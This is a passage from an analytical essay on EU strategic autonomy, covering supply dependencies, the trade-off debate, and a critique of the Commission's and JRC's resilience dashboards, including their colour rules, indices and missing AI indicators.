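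Even a chip factory in Europe does not guarantee supply. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports of the company's chips. Nexperia makes many of them in Hamburg but sends most to China for packaging. The chips are simple and often cost a few cents, but without them German car suppliers had to cut working hours.

The EU passed the Critical Raw Materials Act in 2024. By 2030 the EU wants to mine 10%, process 40% and recycle 25% of its annual consumption of strategic raw materials, and to get no more than 65% of any of them from a single outside country. The 65% limit is generous, since a supplier with that share of imports pushes the concentration index to at least 0.42, above the level at which the Commission's staff had considered imports too concentrated. In February 2026 the Court of Auditors found that efforts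 to diversify imports had not yet produced tangible results.

European cloud projects have been small compared with those of the American companies. France and Germany presented Gaia-X in June 2020, shortly before the foresight report. It became a set of common standards for sharing data rather than a European cloud provider, and the big American companies joined it. In December 2023 the Commission approved up to €1.2 billion in subsidies from seven member states for cloud and edge computing. It has since promised a Cloud and AI Development Act to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and put the proposal in its 2026 work programme. More capacity won't make Europe autonomous if the same three companies run the new data centres.

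### Whether autonomy is worth its cost

The best economic argument for intervening is that companies do not bear the full cost of a shortage. An importer weighs the price of a second supplier against its own lost profits, but has no reason to count the losses of hospitals or of factories further down the chain, so it may diversify less than the public interest requires. The European Commission made this argument in 2021, but added that companies could handle ordinary interruptions themselves.

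Events since 2020 have strengthened the case for reducing these dependencies. The European Commission reports that export restrictions on industrial raw materials have increased more than five-fold since 2009. In April 2025 China imposed export controls on several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and within weeks some European car suppliers had stopped production lines. The Commission concedes that autonomy may bring upfront costs and reduce efficiency in the short term. Some economists accept these drawbacks. *Protect imports, rebalance exports*, a 2026 article, describes a debate in which one side argues that reducing dependencies should now come before improving performance.

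Free-trade economists respond that producing more at home is a poor way to protect against shocks. In the first months of the pandemic, Baldwin and Evenett (2020) collected arguments against turning inward in *COVID-19 and Trade Policy*. Guinea and Forsthuber argue that because EU countries are close together and closely integrated, a pandemic or a nuclear accident is likely to hit many of them at once, and concentrating production inside the EU would make such a shock worse. They calculate that the four largest EU suppliers provided 79% of France's imports from within the EU, while the share of the top four falls to 65% when imports from the rest of the world are included.

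Trade in face masks during the pandemic supports Guinea and Forsthuber's case against relying on home production. EU countries' imports of masks from one another rose by 45%, while those from outside the EU rose by 769%. Home production also tends to cost more, and Guinea and Forsthuber argue that citizens of the poorest countries would feel this most. They recommend stockpiles, lower tariffs, common standards and more trading partners instead.

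The European Investment Bank's *Shock waves from turbulent times* (June 2025) suggests that companies face a trade-off when they import essential inputs from China. In its survey, firms that do so are more likely to report disruptions, but also more likely to report falling input prices. Importers of essential inputs also have more trouble finding alternative suppliers inside the EU than outside it, which favours new trading partners over production within the EU.

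Much of the disagreement arises because each side has a different kind of shock in mind. Guinea and Forsthuber argue that having many firms in many places makes an economy more resilient to random shocks, and for masks or medicines they have the better case. But a government that restricts exports on purpose will choose goods that buyers cannot easily get elsewhere. To diversify the supply of rare earths, as free traders propose, someone has to build mines and processing plants outside China and keep them open when Chinese prices fall. That costs money wherever the plants are, so diversifying is not cheap either.

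## How the report proposed to measure digital resilience

The Commission proposed "resilience dashboards" to find out whether its policies were making the EU more resilient. These are tables in which a colour shows how each member state performs on each indicator. The 2020 report contains prototypes for all four dimensions, which the Commission presented as examples of the "look and feel" of a later tool.

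### The colour rule

For each indicator, the European Commission pooled the values of all member states for every year since 2007. It then calculated the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values are spread. It colours a country blue if its latest value is at least one standard deviation better than the mean, yellow if it is at least one standard deviation worse, and light blue if it is in between.

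If the mean is 50, the standard deviation is 10 and higher values are better, a country with a value of 62 is blue, one with 55 is light blue and one with 38 is yellow. A country with 41 is also light blue, although it is nearly as weak as the yellow one.

Because the pool includes old data, recent values tend to look good when every country is improving. If all member states gained five points a year, from 20 in 2007 to 80 in 2019, the pool would have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 19, so blue would start at about 69. Every country would be blue in 2019, and so would one that lagged ten points behind the others. When every country is getting worse, recent values tend to look bad. The Commission noted population ageing and rising travel as vulnerabilities that many countries shared, and both had been growing for years.

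The pool also contains only EU countries. If all of them were far behind the United States and China in some technology, the best of them could still be coloured blue. The Joint Research Centre's *Prototype dashboard for monitoring the social and economic dimension of resilience* (2020) warns that the colours are relative. For example, a country counted as strong on poverty if no more than about 16.4% of its people were at risk of poverty or social exclusion.

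### The digital prototype

The Commission based the digital prototype on its Digital Economy and Society Index (DESI), which tracks member states' digital progress. The European Commission's *Digital Economy and Society Index 2020 Methodological Note* (2020) lists the five dimensions DESI then had: connectivity, human capital, use of internet services, businesses' use of digital technology, and digital public services. Each consisted of several indicators, which the Commission weighted and combined into a score.

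The European Commission took indicators of digital capacities, such as e-government and digital skills, from DESI. It added others that the pandemic had shown to be important, including telework and e-health. Many countries looked strong in e-government and in the digital economy overall, while the results for digital skills, telework and e-health were mixed. The Commission explained the strong results by the growing adoption of new technologies. When adoption is growing, the colour rule makes recent values look better than they are.

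The Commission wanted a digital dashboard to identify technologies in which the EU's strategic autonomy is at risk, so that investment could be directed there. A dashboard based on DESI is badly suited to this because DESI mostly measures how widely people, firms and governments use digital technology, and a country can improve its score by buying foreign equipment.

The Commission listed vulnerabilities linked to the widespread use of AI, and the number of jobs at risk from automation, among the indicators that foresight might help to add to the prototype later. It did not present the prototype itself as a measure of the risks from AI or automation. It saw its AI Watch project, which monitored the development and uptake of AI, as a possible source for the indicator on AI vulnerabilities.

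### The 2021 version and its audit

After consulting member states, EU institutions, employers and trade unions, the Commission launched the full dashboards in November 2021. *Resilience dashboards for the social and economic, green, digital, and geopolitical dimensions* (2021) uses five colours instead of three and a new rule for assigning them. The best 12.5% of the values in the pool are dark blue, the next 25% light blue, the middle 25% grey, the next 25% light orange and the worst 12.5% dark orange. Arrows show whether a country has improved or declined noticeably over five years.

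Because digital technology changes quickly, the Commission shortened the pool for digital indicators to 2015–2020. This reduces the effect of a rising trend but does not remove it. If every country's 2020 value were better than every earlier value, the 2020 values would fill the top sixth of the pool. Three-quarters of the countries would then be dark blue and the rest light blue.

The Commission also added an international comparison, which the prototype lacked. Separate dashboards compared the EU as a whole with 15 other countries. Only Switzerland and South Korea did better than the EU on digital vulnerabilities. In digital capacities, the EU came behind the United States, Japan and Australia, and roughly level with China and India. The EU's good result on vulnerabilities is surprising, because the Commission was worried about its reliance on foreign chips and cloud services. The indicators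 probably do little to measure that reliance.

The Joint Research Centre's *JRC Statistical Audit of the Resilience Dashboards* (2021) examined the July 2021 draft, testing the quality of the data, the conceptual and statistical coherence of the framework, and how modelling assumptions affected the results. The auditors found that the indicators within each dashboard were diverse, and they supported combined scores as a "navigation tool" for exploring the details. The European Commission reported that the audit had confirmed its methodological choices and the robustness of its approach, which sounds like a broader endorsement. The auditors and the researchers who built the dashboards both worked for the JRC, though in separate centres.

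### How the combined scores work

The combined scores are called synthetic resilience indices. For each indicator, the JRC calculates a country's position in the pool of values. A position of 70% means that 70% of the values are lower. A country's digital vulnerability index is the median of its positions on all the digital vulnerability indicators, and its digital capacity index is calculated the same way from the capacity indicators.

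The median keeps one extreme value from distorting the score, but it can also hide serious weaknesses. Suppose a country has a position of 20% on eight of the 14 digital vulnerability indicators and 100%, the worst possible, on the other six. Its index is 20%, which suggests low vulnerability, whereas the average would be about 54%. This is a drawback in a measure of resilience because a single bottleneck can stop a whole system. The Joint Research Centre acknowledges that one indicator can reveal a bottleneck in a country that otherwise does well, and advises readers to look at all the indicators together.

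The digital dashboard's division into vulnerabilities and capacities is less informative than it seems. Half of the 14 vulnerabilities are the lack of something useful, such as cloud services, telework or training. The European Commission found a strong negative correlation between the digital vulnerability and capacity indices, so countries with high capacities usually had low vulnerabilities. Both indices may largely measure how digitalised a country is. In the geopolitical dimension, the correlation was positive, and the two indices clearly measure different things.

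### Updates from 2023 to 2025

The Joint Research Centre's *Resilience Dashboards* (2023) has 124 indicators, 30 of them digital. That year the Commission made the tool a regular part of policymaking by adding a resilience annex with the synthetic indices to its country reports for the European Semester, the EU's yearly review of national economic policies. The 2024 reports also had a resilience annex.

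The Joint Research Centre (JRC) added overall indices that combine all four dimensions in spring 2024, according to its *Resilience dashboards* page. The Commission had raised the idea of a single resilience index in 2020, but the JRC publishes one index for vulnerabilities and another for capacities. The data were updated in summer 2025 as the European Commission's *Resilience Dashboards* (2025), whose record is dated 6 October 2025. The JRC has also extended the approach to 242 regions, which *Regional Resilience Dashboard for the EU*, by Heriaud, Joossens and Le Blanc, assesses separately.

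The European Commission (2021) also rearranged DESI around the four main areas of the EU's digital targets for 2030. By 2023, it had become a dashboard of indicators for tracking those targets (European Commission, *DESI 2023 Methodological note*, 2023).

### What the digital dashboard measures now

The Joint Research Centre (2025) lists the same 30 digital indicators as in 2023. Many of them concern information and communication technology (ICT).

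| Area | Vulnerabilities | Capacities |
|---|---|---|
| Personal life | Firms without ICT training; employees who do not telework; teachers who need ICT training | Online rentals from private individuals; advanced digital skills of adults; advanced digital skills of young people; use of online courses; use of social networks; online learning by young people; master's graduates in ICT |
| Industry | Trade deficit in ICT goods; trade deficit in ICT services; gender gap among ICT specialists; firms without cloud services; broadband gap between large and small firms | Investment per employee in high-tech sectors; firms seeking ICT specialists; ICT share of the economy; ICT share of business research; e-commerce sales |
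| Public services | Lack of 5G readiness; lack of online services for businesses; people not using digital public services; broadband gap between cities and rural areas | Online medical appointments; digital tools for courts |
| Cybersecurity | Cybercrime experienced by people; security incidents in firms | Awareness of cybercrime risks; Global Cybersecurity Index |

None of the 30 indicators measures the use of AI or the vulnerabilities that come with it. In 2021 the European Commission predicted that AI-based technologies would become "the new normal" and that the dashboard would probably need new indicators. Eurostat surveys companies on their use of AI, and the EU's digital targets for 2030 cover it, so a lack of data does not explain the gap.

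The JRC put its indicator for automation in the social and economic dashboard. It measures the share of manufacturing jobs that are in occupations the JRC considers at risk, such as machine operators and clerks. It leaves out workers outside manufacturing, including translators and call-centre staff, some of whose work language models can do. The indicator can also move in the wrong direction, because if factories replace their clerks with software, the share of jobs at risk falls and the country appears less vulnerable.

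The two trade deficits come closest to measuring dependence on foreign technology. The Joint Research Centre defines each as imports minus exports, divided by GDP. Neither distinguishes suppliers in the EU from those outside it. The services figure also covers construction, postal services and royalties, so a country could offset heavy spending on American software by exporting construction services.

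The cloud indicator counts firms that do not buy intermediate or sophisticated cloud services, so a country looks more resilient when its companies buy more from Amazon or Microsoft. That is reasonable if the danger is falling behind in technology, but those purchases also make the country more vulnerable to a foreign government or company cutting off the service.

The JRC's geopolitical dashboard measures concentration among suppliers outside the EU, but only for imports in general, base metals and energy. More specific measurement is possible. *Member states’ resilience efforts fall short of looming challenges* (2025), from MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, uses 98 indicators to track 11 European countries' vulnerabilities to China and efforts to reduce them. It finds only limited improvement.

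### Objections to the indices

*Monitoring resilience in the EU* (Benczur, Cariboni and colleagues, 2023) compared data up to 2021 with data up to 2020 to describe how each member state's resilience had changed. It also published the first overall indices for each country. Pooling old and new data helps to track change, because comparing countries within a single year could not show whether resilience had changed in all of them. But one extra year of data is too little to establish a trend, and a change in an index does not show whether EU policy caused it, which was the Commission's original question. The data also end in 2021, before Russia's gas cuts tested one of the EU's main vulnerabilities.

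The Joint Research Centre argues that it doesn't need to weight its indicators because they are balanced across areas. This is hard to accept for the digital dashboard, where seven of the 16 capacities concern personal life and only two concern cybersecurity. Without weights, online courses and social networks have more influence on the index than protection against attacks.

The data are often old. In the 2023 edition, the cybercrime figures were from 2019, and the figures on teachers' training were from 2018 and did not cover Germany or Poland. The Dutch figure for the ICT sector's share of the economy was from 2013. Even in the 2025 edition, most of the social and economic data are from 2022 or 2023. A two-year delay does little harm when measuring population ageing, but it matters much more when measuring technology.

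The European Commission answers that the dashboards are meant to help governments assess themselves and identify areas that need further analysis, not to rank countries. The Commission chose relative colours because an absolute standard would require agreement on what level is critical, often in fields such as education and taxation where member states decide for themselves. This defence is sensible for the detailed tables but less convincing for the synthetic indices, which the JRC publishes as maps and anyone can sort into a ranking.

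The Commission answers the objection that the dashboards use old data by saying that they look forward through their choice of indicators, which is meant to cover whatever may matter in future. It links each indicator to a megatrend, though some of the links are loose. The JRC, for example, links both the lack of cloud services and the trade deficit in ICT goods to the changing nature of work. If foresight enters the dashboards only through the choice of indicators, that choice is the fairest test of their foresight. In 2025, the digital dashboard still had no indicator for vulnerabilities linked to AI, five years after the Commission had suggested measuring them.
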